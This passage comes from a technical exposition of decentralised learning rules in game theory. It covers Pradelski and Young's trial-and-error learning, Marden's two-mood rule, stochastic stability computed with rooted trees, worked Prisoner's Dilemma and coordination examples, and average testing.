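and the constants must keep $F$ between 0 and $1/(2n)$ and $G$ between 0 and $1/2$, where $n$ is the number of agents.

Since ε is below 1, a smaller exponent means a larger probability. For example, with $F(u) = 0.1 - 0.001u$ and ε = 0.01, a discontent agent accepts a payoff of 50 with probability 0.79 and a payoff of 10 with probability 0.66. Young's original rule also made discontent agents more likely to accept high payoffs, but with probabilities that did not depend on ε. Here, the ratio of the probability of accepting a higher payoff to that of accepting a lower one grows without limit as ε shrinks, so even a small difference in payoff becomes decisive in the limit.

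Pradelski and Young give a psychological reason for treating the two moods differently. A content agent compares the payoff from one experiment with the payoff it is used to, so it responds to the gain. A discontent agent has usually tried many actions since it last had a reliable benchmark, so it responds to the level of the current payoff. Pradelski and Young don't claim that people behave this way. Whether they do doesn't matter for engineering applications, because engineers can program the rule into the machines.

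### Resistance and rooted trees

Where the agents spend their time depends on which states they can get stuck in and how hard it is to move between them. If ε were zero, the system would stay forever in any state where all agents are content and their benchmark payoffs match their benchmark actions. It would also stay forever in any state where all agents are discontent, because every agent would keep searching and none would accept anything. A discontent agent ignores its benchmarks, so all these discontent states count as one, called $D$. From any other state, the system reaches either $D$ or one of the content states described above without further experiments.

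When ε is small but positive, the system occasionally moves between them. The resistance of a move is the power of ε in its probability. Resistances add along a path because probabilities multiply. An experiment adds 1, accepting it adds $G(\Delta)$, and accepting a payoff $u$ while discontent adds $F(u)$.

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved the theorem about trees from the previous section. Its proof uses a formula for the long-run share of time in a state $x$:

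$$\mu^{\varepsilon}(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_y p(y)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{T} \prod_{(y \to z) \in T} P^{\varepsilon}(y \to z),$$

where the sum for $p(x)$ runs over all trees $T$ rooted at $x$ (those whose arrows all lead to $x$) and $P^{\varepsilon}(y \to z)$ is the probability of moving from $y$ to $z$. With only two states, each has a single tree consisting of one arrow, and the formula gives the share $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2)$ from the toy case in the first section.

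Each product in the formula shrinks like ε raised to the total resistance of its tree, so as ε goes to zero, the product for the tree with the smallest total dominates the others. The stochastically stable states are therefore exactly those with the lowest stochastic potential, which is the smallest total resistance of any tree rooted at that state. A state has a low stochastic potential if it is easy to reach from other states and hard to leave.

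### Two ways to coordinate

Pradelski and Young work through a game in which two players want to choose the same action:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 40, 40 | 30, 10 |
| Player 1 plays B | 10, 30 | 50, 50 |

Both (A,A) and (B,B) are equilibria, and (B,B) is better for both players. But A is safer, because it earns 35 on average against an opponent who is equally likely to play either action, while B earns 30. Game theorists call (A,A) the risk-dominant equilibrium and (B,B) the Pareto-dominant one.

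The example uses $F(u) = 0.1 - 0.001u$ and $G(\Delta) = 0.5 - 0.01\Delta$. Suppose the players are content at (A,B), earning 30 and 10. If player 1 tries B, it earns 50, a gain of 20, and adopts B with probability $\varepsilon^{0.3}$. Player 2's payoff also rises, so it becomes hopeful and then content with its new payoff. The move to (B,B) takes one experiment and one acceptance, so its resistance is 1.3. If player 2 tries A instead, its payoff rises by 30, and the resistance of the move to (A,A) is 1.2.

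Leaving (B,B) is harder because no single experiment raises the experimenter's payoff. If player 1 tries A, it gets 30 instead of 50, so it doesn't adopt A. Player 2's payoff drops to 10, which makes it watchful. If player 1 experiments again in the next round, player 2 becomes discontent and starts choosing at random; otherwise player 2 recovers. Once discontent, player 2 plays A twice in a row with probability 1/4 while player 1 is back at B. Player 1's payoff is then 10, and it becomes discontent as well. The two experiments give a resistance of 2. The same argument applies to (A,A).

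Once both players are discontent, they settle on a profile if both happen to play their actions in it and both accept. The resistance is $2F(50) = 0.10$ for (B,B) and $2F(40) = 0.12$ for (A,A).

| From | To | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| (A,A) or (B,B) | $D$ | 2 |
| (A,B) or (B,A) | (A,A) | 1.2 |
| (A,B) or (B,A) | (B,B) | 1.3 |
| $D$ | (B,B) | 0.10 |
| $D$ | (A,A) | 0.12 |
| $D$ | (A,B) or (B,A) | 0.16 |

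The tree rooted at (B,B) with the lowest total has arrows from (A,A) to $D$, from (A,B) and (B,A) to (A,A), and from $D$ to (B,B). Its total is $2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.10 = 4.50$. The lowest total is $2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.12 = 4.52$ for trees rooted at (A,A), 5.36 for trees rooted at (A,B) or (B,A), and 6.40 for trees rooted at $D$. Since (B,B) has the smallest of these totals, it is the only stochastically stable outcome.

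Many other learning models favour (A,A). Suppose each player best-replies to a sample of nine past actions by opponents and occasionally makes a mistake. A is the better reply if at least four of the nine are A, so four mistakes can move the players from (B,B) to (A,A), while the reverse takes six. These numbers depend on the losses from a mismatch, which are larger for B players. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, any drop in payoff that lasts two rounds makes a player discontent, whether the loss is 10 or 40, so both equilibria are equally hard to leave. They differ only in how attractive they are to discontent players, who care about the payoff itself.

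Ordinary log-linear learning, from which the new rule takes its exponential acceptance probabilities, also selects (A,A). According to *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it selects the profile that maximises the potential in games that have one. A potential is a function, common to all agents, that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whichever agent switches. In this game it can be set to 30 at (A,A), 20 at (B,B) and 0 elsewhere. The potential reflects the agents' incentives to switch, not their total payoff.

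(B,B) has only a very small advantage, though. When both players are discontent, they are $\varepsilon^{-0.02}$ times as likely to settle together on (B,B) in the next round as on (A,A). With ε = 0.01 that is a factor of 1.1, and a factor of 2 requires an ε of about $10^{-15}$. A steeper $F$ would increase the advantage, but $F$ must stay between 0 and 1/4 for payoffs from 10 to 50, so the gap of 0.02 can't grow beyond 0.125. Even at that limit, the factor would be only about 1.8 at ε = 0.01. Pradelski and Young acknowledge that their proof relies on taking ε to zero, and leave open whether the rule already favours the best equilibrium at more practical values.

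### The general argument

The same accounting works in any game that is interdependent, which ensures that discontent can spread from one agent to all the others. Let $S(z)$ be the largest amount any agent could gain by deviating alone from state $z$. Leaving an equilibrium always has resistance 2. Leaving any other content state has resistance $1 + G(S(z))$, because one agent has to make the most tempting experiment and accept it. Reaching $z$ from general discontent has resistance

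$$\sum_i F(u_i) = n f_0 - f\,W(z),$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff in $z$. The total payoff enters the problem here, even though no agent ever computes it. Each agent accepts or rejects its own payoff, and the probabilities multiply, so the exponents add up to a function of welfare.

To build the trees, Pradelski and Young start with the cheapest arrow out of every state other than $D$. These arrows can't form a loop. When a cheapest arrow leads from one content state directly to another, the experimenter gains and nobody else loses, so welfare rises, and it can't keep rising around a loop. All arrows therefore lead eventually to $D$. To root the tree at $z$ instead, one removes the arrow out of $z$ and adds an arrow from $D$ to $z$. If the original tree has total resistance $R$, the stochastic potential of $z$ is

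$$R - 2 + n f_0 - f\,W(z)$$

if $z$ is an equilibrium, and

$$R - 1 - G(S(z)) + n f_0 - f\,W(z)$$

if it is not.

Among equilibria, only the last term varies, so the rule selects the one with the highest welfare. The bounds on $F$ and $G$ ensure that the selected state is an equilibrium. Because $G$ is below 1/2, the resistance to leaving any equilibrium exceeds that of leaving any other state by more than 1/2. The resistance to reaching a state from general discontent is always less than 1/2. The rule therefore selects even a poor equilibrium over a non-equilibrium profile with far higher welfare. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where (B,B) is the only equilibrium, the new rule leads the players to (B,B), as the old one did.

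The rule adds payoffs across agents, so its choice depends on the units used for each agent's payoffs. Suppose a game has two pure equilibria, one paying 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and the other paying them 1 and 2.5. The first has the higher total, 4 compared with 3.5. If all of player 2's payoffs are doubled, the totals become 5 and 6, and the agents switch to the second equilibrium, although player 2's preferences haven't changed.

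Agents don't all have to use the same parameters. If they experiment at different rates that stay in fixed proportion as ε falls, the exponents don't change, and neither does the selected equilibrium. If each agent has its own decreasing function $F_i$ within the same bounds, the agents select the equilibrium with the lowest $\sum_i F_i(u_i)$. This equilibrium is always Pareto efficient among the pure equilibria, but it need not have the highest total payoff, because an agent with a steeper $F_i$ counts for more. A designer can also choose the functions to pursue a different goal. If every agent used $F(u) = a - b \ln u$, for instance, they would select the equilibrium with the highest *product* of payoffs, a criterion that penalises unequal outcomes.

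### Games without a pure equilibrium

When a game has no pure equilibrium, every content state falls under the second formula, and the stochastically stable states are those that maximise

$$f\,W(z) - g\,S(z).$$

High welfare makes a state easier to reach, and a large temptation to deviate makes it easier to leave. Pradelski and Young illustrate the trade-off with this game:

| Profile | Payoffs | Welfare | Largest gain from deviating |
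|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 30, 30 | 60 | 10 |
| (A,B) | 0, 40 | 40 | 10 |
| (B,A) | 24, 23 | 47 | 6 |
| (B,B) | 10, 20 | 30 | 3 |

The ratio $g/f$ determines the outcome. Below 3.25, the agents spend nearly all their time at (A,A), the social optimum. Between 3.25 and about 5.67 they favour (B,A), and above about 5.67 they favour (B,B). Someone who cares only about welfare would therefore make $g$ small, so that content agents are only slightly more likely to accept large gains than small ones.

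Having a pure equilibrium can lower welfare under this rule. Suppose $g/f$ is 1 and player 2's payoff at (B,A) drops from 23 to 19. Player 2 no longer gains by leaving (B,B), so (B,B) becomes a pure equilibrium and the agents move there from (A,A). Welfare falls from 60 to 30, even though the agents almost never played (B,A).

### The best coarse correlated equilibrium

Agents can often earn more by coordinating on several profiles than by staying at one. *Selecting efficient correlated equilibria through distributed learning* (Marden, 2017) gives a completely uncoupled rule for this. In any finite game with generic payoffs, the frequencies of play match a coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare a very high proportion of the time. A variant does the same for correlated equilibria. Regret-based rules bring the frequencies close to one of these sets of equilibria but don't select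 its best member.

Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015), in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, explain how the rule works using a variant of Shapley's game, where $\delta$ is a small positive number:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, −δ | −δ, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 0, 0 | 1, −δ | −δ, 1 |
| B | −δ, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, −δ |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time and earn about 1/3 each. They would earn about 1/2 each if they avoided the three profiles that pay nothing and played the other six equally often. This distribution of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and no single profile has a higher total payoff. Marden's rule leads the players into a fixed cycle in which player 1 repeats T, T, M, M, B, B while player 2 repeats L, M, M, R, R, L, so they play each of the six profiles once per cycle.

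A rival who worked out the cycle could exploit it, though this doesn't matter for a team of machines with no opponents. Borowski and colleagues avoid the cycle by letting all agents see a common random number between 0 and 1 in each round. An agent's strategy divides this interval into equal parts and assigns an action to each part. In Shapley's game, six parts with the two sequences above would produce the right mixture, and an outsider who couldn't see the number would be unable to predict the next profile.

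The selection mechanism resembles Pradelski and Young's. A discontent agent picks a strategy at random and accepts it with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, where $u$ is its average payoff, so combinations of strategies with a high total payoff are again the easiest to reach. A content agent occasionally tries one fixed action, ignoring the random number, and adopts it if its payoff rises. In a coarse correlated equilibrium no agent gains by committing to a fixed action, so these experiments fail and the equilibrium is harder to leave than other combinations of strategies.

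Borowski and colleagues simulated their rule on a smaller problem in which (T,R) pays 0.85 and 0.75 and (B,L) pays 0.75 and 0.85. Neither profile is an equilibrium by itself, because at each, one player could earn 1 by switching actions. Mixing them equally is a coarse correlated equilibrium with welfare 1.6, since a player who committed to the action that can earn 1 would earn it only half the time and nothing otherwise. The best pure equilibria have welfare 1, and Pradelski and Young's rule would select one of those. In 20 runs of 100,000 iterations, the agents spent 9% of the second half at the best mixture with ε = 0.15, 84% with ε = 0.015 and 87% with ε = 0.01. Borowski and colleagues did not try smaller values of ε because they make convergence much slower.

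These simulations used a looser payoff tolerance than the theorem, which sets it equal to ε. With two agents, the theorem also requires them to hold each strategy for more than $\varepsilon^{-5}$ rounds, which is over ten billion for ε = 0.01. This kind of coordination also doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where (B,B) is the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

### Known maximum payoffs, noise and a falling ε

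Agents who follow Pradelski and Young's rule keep experimenting even when they can't do better. Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025), in *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, remove this needless experimentation for agents who know the highest payoff they could receive. With that payoff scaled to 1, a content agent whose benchmark payoff is 1 stops experimenting. If the game has a profile that pays everyone 1, play converges almost surely to such a profile and stays there. If the players in the coordination game knew that 50 was the maximum, they would eventually settle permanently at (B,B).

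Babichenko's theorem rules out almost sure convergence to pure equilibria for completely uncoupled agents in almost all games that have them. Taupin and colleagues' result is compatible with this theorem because their agents know something about their payoff functions, and because few games have a profile that gives every agent its maximum at once. In all other games, their rule behaves like the original. If a pure equilibrium exists, it selects the one with the highest total payoff, and otherwise it balances welfare against agents' incentive to deviate. The conditions on $F$ and $G$ are somewhat looser, so $F$ can be steeper, which gives a clearer preference for high welfare.

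Random payoffs cause a more serious problem. An agent whose payoff fluctuates by itself would take an unlucky round as a sign that others had changed their actions. In a second version of the rule, agents therefore keep the same action for a block of

$$\tau = \lceil \tau_0 \log(1/\varepsilon) \rceil$$

rounds and use the average payoff. They also sort payoffs into bins of width $\delta$ and ignore any move to a neighbouring bin. The theorem requires $2\tau_0\delta^2 \ge 1$. By a standard inequality, the chance that a block's average is too high by $\delta$ is then at most ε, and the same holds for being too low. Misleading averages are thus about as rare as experiments, or rarer. With ε = 0.01, bins of width 0.1 require blocks of 231 rounds, and bins of width 0.01 require 23,026.

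Bins also make the result approximate. If the game has a pure equilibrium, the agents end up either at profiles that give everyone nearly the maximum payoff or at profiles where nobody can gain more than $3\delta$ by deviating and the average payoff is at most $2\delta$ below that of the best pure equilibrium. (Taupin and colleagues state the $2\delta$ bound for total welfare, but their derivation gives $2n\delta$.) Narrow enough bins would identify the best equilibrium exactly, though Taupin and colleagues doubt that the necessary blocks would be practical.

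For payoffs without noise, they also consider lowering ε during the run, as in simulated annealing, an optimisation method that gradually reduces the randomness of a search. With a fixed ε, the agents always spend some share of their time away from the best state. If ε falls slowly enough, the probability of being there tends to 1. Writing $\varepsilon_k$ for the value in round $k$, the exact condition is

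$$\sum_k \varepsilon_k^{\Gamma} = \infty,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the resistance of escaping from the hardest trap that doesn't contain a best state. In the coordination game under Pradelski and Young's rule, the trap is (A,A) and $\Gamma = 2$, so $\varepsilon_k = 1/\sqrt{k}$ is slow enough. If ε fell like $1/k$ instead, the players might stay at (A,A) forever.

The guarantee is weak for any run of realistic length. With the best schedule, the probability of ending a run of $N$ rounds in the wrong state falls as a power of $1/N$. In the coordination game, the exponent is the gap between the two trees divided by the resistance of leaving (A,A), or $0.02/2 = 0.01$. Running the process a thousand times longer would reduce the bound by about 7%. Taupin and colleagues describe such rates as "not very fast in practice" and suggest that lowering ε exponentially may give better results, even though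 convergence is then no longer guaranteed.

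## Reaching the social optimum when it is not an equilibrium

Pradelski and Young's rule leads agents to the best pure equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is still (B,B), with a welfare of 0.4, because the social optimum (A,A) is not an equilibrium. Marden and colleagues found a simpler rule that leads agents to (A,A). Agents who follow it see only their own payoffs. In any interdependent game, they spend nearly all their time at a social optimum if ε is small enough, whether or not that optimum is an equilibrium.

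Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the payoffs so that the optimum becomes an equilibrium. In a wind farm, they could credit each turbine with its marginal contribution, which is the farm's total power minus what the total would be if that turbine stood idle. A turbine's setting doesn't affect the amount subtracted, so the turbine can raise its contribution only by raising the total. But as Marden and colleagues point out, calculating these contributions may be impossible without a good model of how the turbines affect one another. Road charges can correct drivers' incentives in a similar way, though Pradelski and Young note that a central mechanism must set the charge on each route. Marden and colleagues leave the payoffs alone and change how agents respond to them.

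### A rule with two moods

The rule assumes payoffs of at least 0 and less than 1. Each agent remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. The mood determines how it chooses its next action:

- A content agent plays its benchmark action with probability $1 - \varepsilon^c$. Otherwise it experiments with one of its other actions, chosen uniformly at random.
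- A discontent agent picks any of its actions uniformly at random.

The constant $c$ must be at least $n$, the number of agents. After receiving its payoff $u$, the agent updates its memory:

- If it was content, played its benchmark action and received its benchmark payoff, it changes nothing.
- In all other cases, the action it just played and the payoff it just received become its new benchmarks. It is then content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$ and discontent otherwise.

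With ε = 0.01, an agent that has to reconsider accepts a payoff of 0.9 with probability 0.63, a payoff of 0.5 with probability 0.1, and a payoff of 0 with probability 0.01.

Agents have no watchful or hopeful moods in which to wait out a temporary disturbance, so one round with an unfamiliar payoff makes them reconsider, even if the payoff went up. An agent that experiments either adopts the new action or becomes discontent, and can't go back to its old benchmark.

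Under Pradelski and Young's rule, equilibria had an advantage because leaving one took two experiments. The two-mood rule removes this advantage, since a single experiment can break up any profile. All profiles are then equally hard to leave, so the agents' long-run behaviour depends on which one is easiest for them to settle on.

### The theorem and its proof

Marden and colleagues prove that if all agents in an interdependent game follow the rule, a state is stochastically stable exactly when its benchmark actions form a socially optimal profile, each agent's benchmark payoff is the one it receives at that profile, and every agent is content. Their theorem assumes $c > n$, but Shah and Marden show that $c = n$ also works.

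The proof uses the tree method from the previous section, so it starts with the states that would last forever if ε were zero. Each of the game's $K$ action profiles $a$ has one such state, $z_a$, in which every agent is content with that profile and the payoffs it gives. Once all the agents were discontent, they would also stay discontent forever, and $D$ again stands for the set of all such states.

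No other state can last. If some agents are discontent and others content, interdependence lets discontent spread until no agent is content, as in Young's proof. If every agent is content but one has an outdated benchmark payoff, that agent becomes discontent in the next round, and discontent spreads in the same way.

The next step is to find the resistances between these states:

- Moving from $z_a$ to $D$ has resistance $c$. One agent has to experiment, and after that everyone can become discontent without any further unlikely event.
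- Moving from $D$ to $z_a$ has resistance $n - W(a)$. Every agent has to accept its payoff at $a$, and agent $i$ does so with resistance $1 - U_i(a)$. Adding these up over all agents gives $n - W(a)$.
- Moving from one content state to another has resistance of at least $c$, because nothing changes until someone experiments.

Welfare again enters through the multiplication of acceptance probabilities, as it did under Pradelski and Young's rule. The simplest tree rooted at $z_a$ has an arrow from each of the other $K - 1$ content states to $D$, and one from $D$ to $z_a$. Its total resistance is

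$$c(K-1) + n - W(a).$$

No other tree rooted at $z_a$ has a lower total resistance. In any such tree, the path from $D$ to $z_a$ passes through $m \ge 0$ other content states. Leaving each of them requires at least one experiment, and every agent must accept its payoff at $a$ at some point on the path, so the path has a resistance of at least $mc + n - W(a)$. We can replace it with a direct arrow from $D$ to $z_a$ and an arrow back to $D$ from each of the $m$ states, which together have exactly this resistance. We can also redirect any remaining arrow between two content states to $D$ without raising the total. The result is the simple tree, so the formula gives the stochastic potential of $z_a$.

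The first two terms are the same for every profile, so the potential is lowest where $W(a)$ is highest. The tree rooted at $D$ has an arrow from every content state and a total of $cK$. This total exceeds the potential of a social optimum $a^*$ by $c - n + W(a^*)$. When $c$ is at least $n$, the difference is positive unless every payoff in the game is zero.

That last comparison shows that $c$ could often be smaller, since it only has to exceed $n - W(a^*)$. But the agents don't know $W(a^*)$, and $c \ge n$ is large enough in every game. They don't know $n$ either, so the system's designer has to supply an upper bound on it.

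### The Prisoner's Dilemma with c = 2

The running example has four profiles and two players. With $c = 2$, the term $c(K-1)$ equals 6, and the resistances are as follows.

| State | Welfare | Resistance of leaving | Resistance of settling there from $D$ | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| (A,B) or (B,A) | 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| (B,B) | 0.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
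| $D$ | – | 1.0 | – | 8.0 |

Mutual cooperation has the lowest potential, so (A,A) is the only stochastically stable profile. The equilibrium (B,B) has the highest potential of the four.

Cooperation lasts even though each player could earn more by defecting, because a defection tends to make the other player discontent. Suppose both players are content at (A,A) and player 1 tries B. Player 1 earns 0.8 instead of 0.5, and with ε = 0.01 it accepts this with probability 0.40. Player 2 is still playing A, but its payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0, so it becomes discontent with probability 0.99 and starts choosing at random. Half the time it plays B in the next round, which cuts player 1's payoff to 0.2. Player 1 then also reconsiders, and accepts 0.2 with probability only 0.025. On average, player 1 has earned 0.8 for two rounds, and now both players are searching.

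While they search, each of the four profiles comes up in a quarter of the rounds. The probability that both players accept it at once is

$$\varepsilon^{1.0} = 0.010 \ \text{at (A,A)}, \qquad \varepsilon^{1.2} = 0.0040 \ \text{at (A,B)}, \qquad \varepsilon^{1.6} = 0.0006 \ \text{at (B,B)}.$$

At (A,B), player 2 readily accepts 0.8, but player 1 hardly ever accepts 0. At (B,B), both players usually reject 0.2 and keep searching. They agree most easily on (A,A) because their combined payoff is highest there.

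Cooperation therefore lasts because a defection unsettles all the players, who then tend to settle on high payoffs again. This works a little like the punishment that sustains cooperation in the Folk Theorem, except that player 2 isn't trying to punish anyone and doesn't know that player 1 defected, or even that it exists. But it works only if player 1 follows the rule too, and gives up an action that pays 0.8 as soon as the payoff changes.

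The rule does not favour cooperation as such. Suppose mutual cooperation paid 0.4 each and defecting against a cooperator paid 0.9, with the other payoffs unchanged. The game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but welfare would be 0.8 at (A,A) and 0.9 at (A,B) and (B,A). The players would spend nearly all their time at profiles where one exploits the other, switching roles occasionally.

### Small differences in welfare

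The theorem concerns the limit as ε goes to zero, and at ε = 0.01 play in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still far from that limit. For small ε, the players spend about $\varepsilon^{0.2}$ times as long at each of (A,B) and (B,A) as at (A,A), which is a factor of 0.4 at ε = 0.01. Solving the process numerically at this ε gives a share of about 51% for (A,A), 21% for each of (A,B) and (B,A), and 7% for (B,B), with the players searching in the remaining rounds. Average welfare is then just under 0.9, more than twice its value at the equilibrium. But the share of (A,A) reaches 99% only when ε is about $3 \times 10^{-12}$, and a content player then experiments once in $10^{23}$ rounds.

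Players can avoid this by pausing their search. *Game of Thrones* (Bistritz and Leshem, 2018) adapts the rule to a wireless network problem in which each player chooses a channel and players on the same channel receive nothing. After each search phase, every player takes the action it played most often in recent searches and repeats it for a much longer phase. If the players spent more than half of their search time at the optimum, each player's most frequent action is its part of the optimum. They can then all play the optimum without communicating, and ε only needs to be small enough that they spend more than half of their search time there. The players must start and end the phases at the same times.

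In the Prisoner's Dilemma with ε = 0.01, this would work with some margin. Each player plays A at (A,A) and at one of the two profiles where the players' actions differ, which together make up nearly three-quarters of the rounds.

Bistritz and Leshem also change the exponents. A player accepts a payoff $u$ with a probability proportional to $\varepsilon^{u_{\max} - u}$, where $u_{\max}$ is the highest payoff that player could receive. Subtracting from $u_{\max}$ instead of 1 makes high payoffs easier to accept without changing which profile has the lowest potential. It also allows a smaller $c$, which only needs to be as large as the players' total shortfall from their individual maximums at the optimum. When players compete for a few good channels, that shortfall may be far less than $n$, so content players can experiment much more often. But each player must know or estimate its maximum,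 which Bistritz and Leshem's players do in a separate exploration phase.

Another way is to reduce ε gradually. *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality* (Menon and Baras, 2013) derives conditions under which the probability of playing a social optimum then tends to 1. Bistritz and Leshem object that this result gives no explicit probability after any finite number of rounds. The necessary schedule also looks very slow when there are many agents. If escaping from a bad profile has resistance $c$, the condition on falling ε in the previous section requires the sum of $\varepsilon_k^c$ over all rounds $k$ to be infinite. The schedule $\varepsilon_k = k^{-1/c}$ just satisfies this. With ten agents and $c = 10$, ε would still be about 0.25 after a million rounds.

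### Payoffs that fluctuate

Random changes in payoffs cause trouble here, as they do in trial and error learning. For example, a gust of wind could make content turbines discontent for no good reason.

Ramesh, Schmitt and Lygeros (2016), in *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances*, deal with this by making content agents less sensitive to payoff changes. Let $\rho$ be the largest change in any agent's payoff that random disturbances can cause while all actions stay the same. A content agent that plays its benchmark action ignores any difference of up to $\rho$ between its payoff and its benchmark payoff. For discontent to spread, the agents' effects on one another must be larger than $\rho$, so the game must satisfy a stricter version of interdependence.

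Ramesh and colleagues prove that the stochastically stable states maximise welfare over all combinations of an action profile and a disturbance. The agents therefore end up at the profile with the highest welfare under its most favourable disturbance. That profile need not have the highest average welfare, so the theorem is weaker than it first appears.

For example, suppose one profile always gives two agents 0.55 each. Another gives them 0.6 each in one round out of a hundred and 0.3 each in the rest. Welfare is 1.1 in the first and averages about 0.61 in the second, but the agents will settle on the second if ε is small enough. While searching, they sometimes try it in a lucky round and accept 0.6. The chance of a lucky round doesn't shrink with ε, so waiting for one adds no resistance. Once the agents are content, they stay content with 0.3 because the drop is within the tolerance. Averaging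 payoffs over blocks of rounds, as agents do in the noisy version of trial and error learning, should avoid this mistake but slow learning.

### How the scale of payoffs affects the outcome

Like Pradelski and Young's rule, the two-mood rule adds payoffs across agents, so its result depends on the units in which each agent's payoff is measured. Pradelski and Young write that the learning process implicitly compares welfare between agents, because an agent's payoff directly determines its probability of accepting an action. This goes beyond standard utility theory, in which a person's choices determine their utility only up to a zero point and unit.

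Under the two-mood rule, adding a constant to one agent's payoffs doesn't change which profile is best, as long as the payoffs remain between 0 and 1, because it raises the welfare of every profile by the same amount. Rescaling one agent's payoffs can change which profile is best. Halving player 2's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't change player 2's preferences, but welfare falls to 0.75 at (A,A) while staying at 0.8 at (B,A). The players then spend nearly all their time at (B,A), where player 2 earns nothing, although it could have guaranteed itself 0.1 by always playing B.

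The social optimum can depend on how payoffs are scaled even when both players' payoffs are rescaled in the same way. Squaring all the payoffs keeps each player's ranking of the four profiles but changes welfare to 0.5 at (A,A) and 0.64 at (A,B) and (B,A), so cooperation is no longer the social optimum.

Shah and Marden add a parameter that shows where the comparison between agents comes from. In their version, agent $i$ accepts a payoff with probability $\varepsilon^{b_i(1-u)}$, so a higher $b_i$ makes it less willing to accept poor payoffs. The agents then maximise

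$$\sum_i b_i\,U_i(a)$$

instead of plain welfare. An agent that is harder to please counts for more, because the group rarely settles on a profile that this agent dislikes. (An agent can exploit this by choosing a high $b_i$ for itself.)

Payoffs in a wind farm have a natural common unit, the megawatt, but the rule requires payoffs below 1, so engineers have to divide every turbine's power by the same number. If they divided each turbine's power by its own capacity instead, the rule could favour settings that produce less total power. Suppose a farm has a 2-megawatt turbine and a 5-megawatt turbine, and a change in settings would reduce the small one's output by 0.3 megawatts and raise the large one's by 0.5. Total power would rise by 0.2 megawatts. As shares of capacity, though, the small turbine would lose 0.15 and the large one would gain only 0.1, so the rule would favour the old settings.

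That number should also be as small as possible. If engineers are unsure of the maximum and divide by a number ten times too large, every difference in welfare becomes ten times smaller. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap between (A,A) and (A,B) would be 0.02 instead of 0.2. At ε = 0.01, the players would be only about 1.1 times as likely to settle on (A,A) as on (A,B), compared with 2.5 times before. To restore the old ratio, ε would have to fall to $10^{-20}$.

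### Average testing

Pareto efficiency is a weaker goal than the social optimum, and it doesn't require comparing payoffs between agents, since rescaling one agent's payoffs never changes which outcomes are efficient. *Average Testing and the Efficient Boundary* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2011) proposes a completely uncoupled rule that aims for Pareto efficiency in two-player games. Each player keeps a running average of all its past payoffs. If its latest payoff exceeds this average by more than a small margin $\eta$, it repeats its action. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random.

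The idea that people keep doing what satisfies them and search when they are disappointed is an old one in economics. Arieli and Babichenko cite a 1998 study by Karandikar and colleagues, in which players with slowly changing aspirations and occasional random disturbances learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Average testing extends the link between aspirations and efficiency to almost all two-player games, but in its simplest form it can get stuck, as in this game:

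| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays T | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 plays B | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Suppose both averages are near 1.5. At (T,L), player 1 is satisfied with 2, but player 2 earns nothing and searches until it finds R. Player 1 then earns nothing and switches to B. Player 2 now earns 1 and returns to L, so player 1 earns 1 and returns to T. The cycle repeats forever and gives each player 1.5 on average. They could earn 2 each by alternating between (B,L) and (B,R), but no single profile gives both players more than 1.5, so one is always dissatisfied.

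Arieli and Babichenko solve this by having players choose sequences of $k$ actions. A player repeats its sequence if the sequence's average payoff exceeds the player's long-run average by more than $\eta$. With $k = 2$, player 1 could choose B, B while player 2 chooses L, R. Both would average 2 per round and be satisfied. Long enough sequences also prevent a second trap, in which only one player is searching at any time and the pair never reaches a profile that would satisfy both. Agents with 1-recall face this difficulty in the three-by-three game with the equilibrium (γ,γ).

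The theorem covers generic two-player games, in which no two profiles give the same pair of payoffs and no three payoff pairs lie on a straight line. If $k$ is large enough, the two players' average payoffs converge almost surely to within $3\eta$ of the Pareto-efficient payoffs that also give each player at least its maxmin payoff. A player's maxmin payoff is the most it can guarantee itself by sticking to one action.

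The proof relies on averages becoming harder to move as time goes on. If the current averages are well below the efficient level, some pair of sequences would satisfy both players, and they have a positive chance of finding it within a limited number of blocks. They then repeat these sequences and both averages rise, until one average nearly reaches its player's current payoff and that player starts searching again. The search may go badly for a while, but late in the game the averages cover so many rounds that only a very long run of bad luck could lower them noticeably. The probability of such a run shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds already played, so from some date on, no such drop occurs. A similar argument applies to the maxmin payoff. A player whose average has fallen too low will eventually draw the action that guarantees it this payoff, and will keep that action until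 the average recovers.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. The efficient payoffs that give each player at least this much run from (0.2, 0.68) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0.68, 0.2), so welfare is between 0.88 and 1.0. Welfare is 0.88 if, for example, the players spend 40% of the rounds at (A,A) and 60% at (A,B). Average testing therefore rules out mutual defection as a long-run outcome but doesn't guarantee mutual cooperation. For an accuracy of 0.1, the proof requires sequences of at least 31 actions, so each player chooses among more than two billion sequences.

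The loss can be larger in other games, because the theorem does not distinguish between efficient outcomes. If one efficient outcome gives the players 0.9 and 0.3, for a total of 1.2, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.7, average testing may lead to either. However, average testing protects each player in a way that the two-mood rule does not. When player 2's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are halved, the two-mood rule leaves player 2 with nothing in nearly every round. Under average testing, player 2's average payoff would stay above or close to the 0.1 it can guarantee itself.

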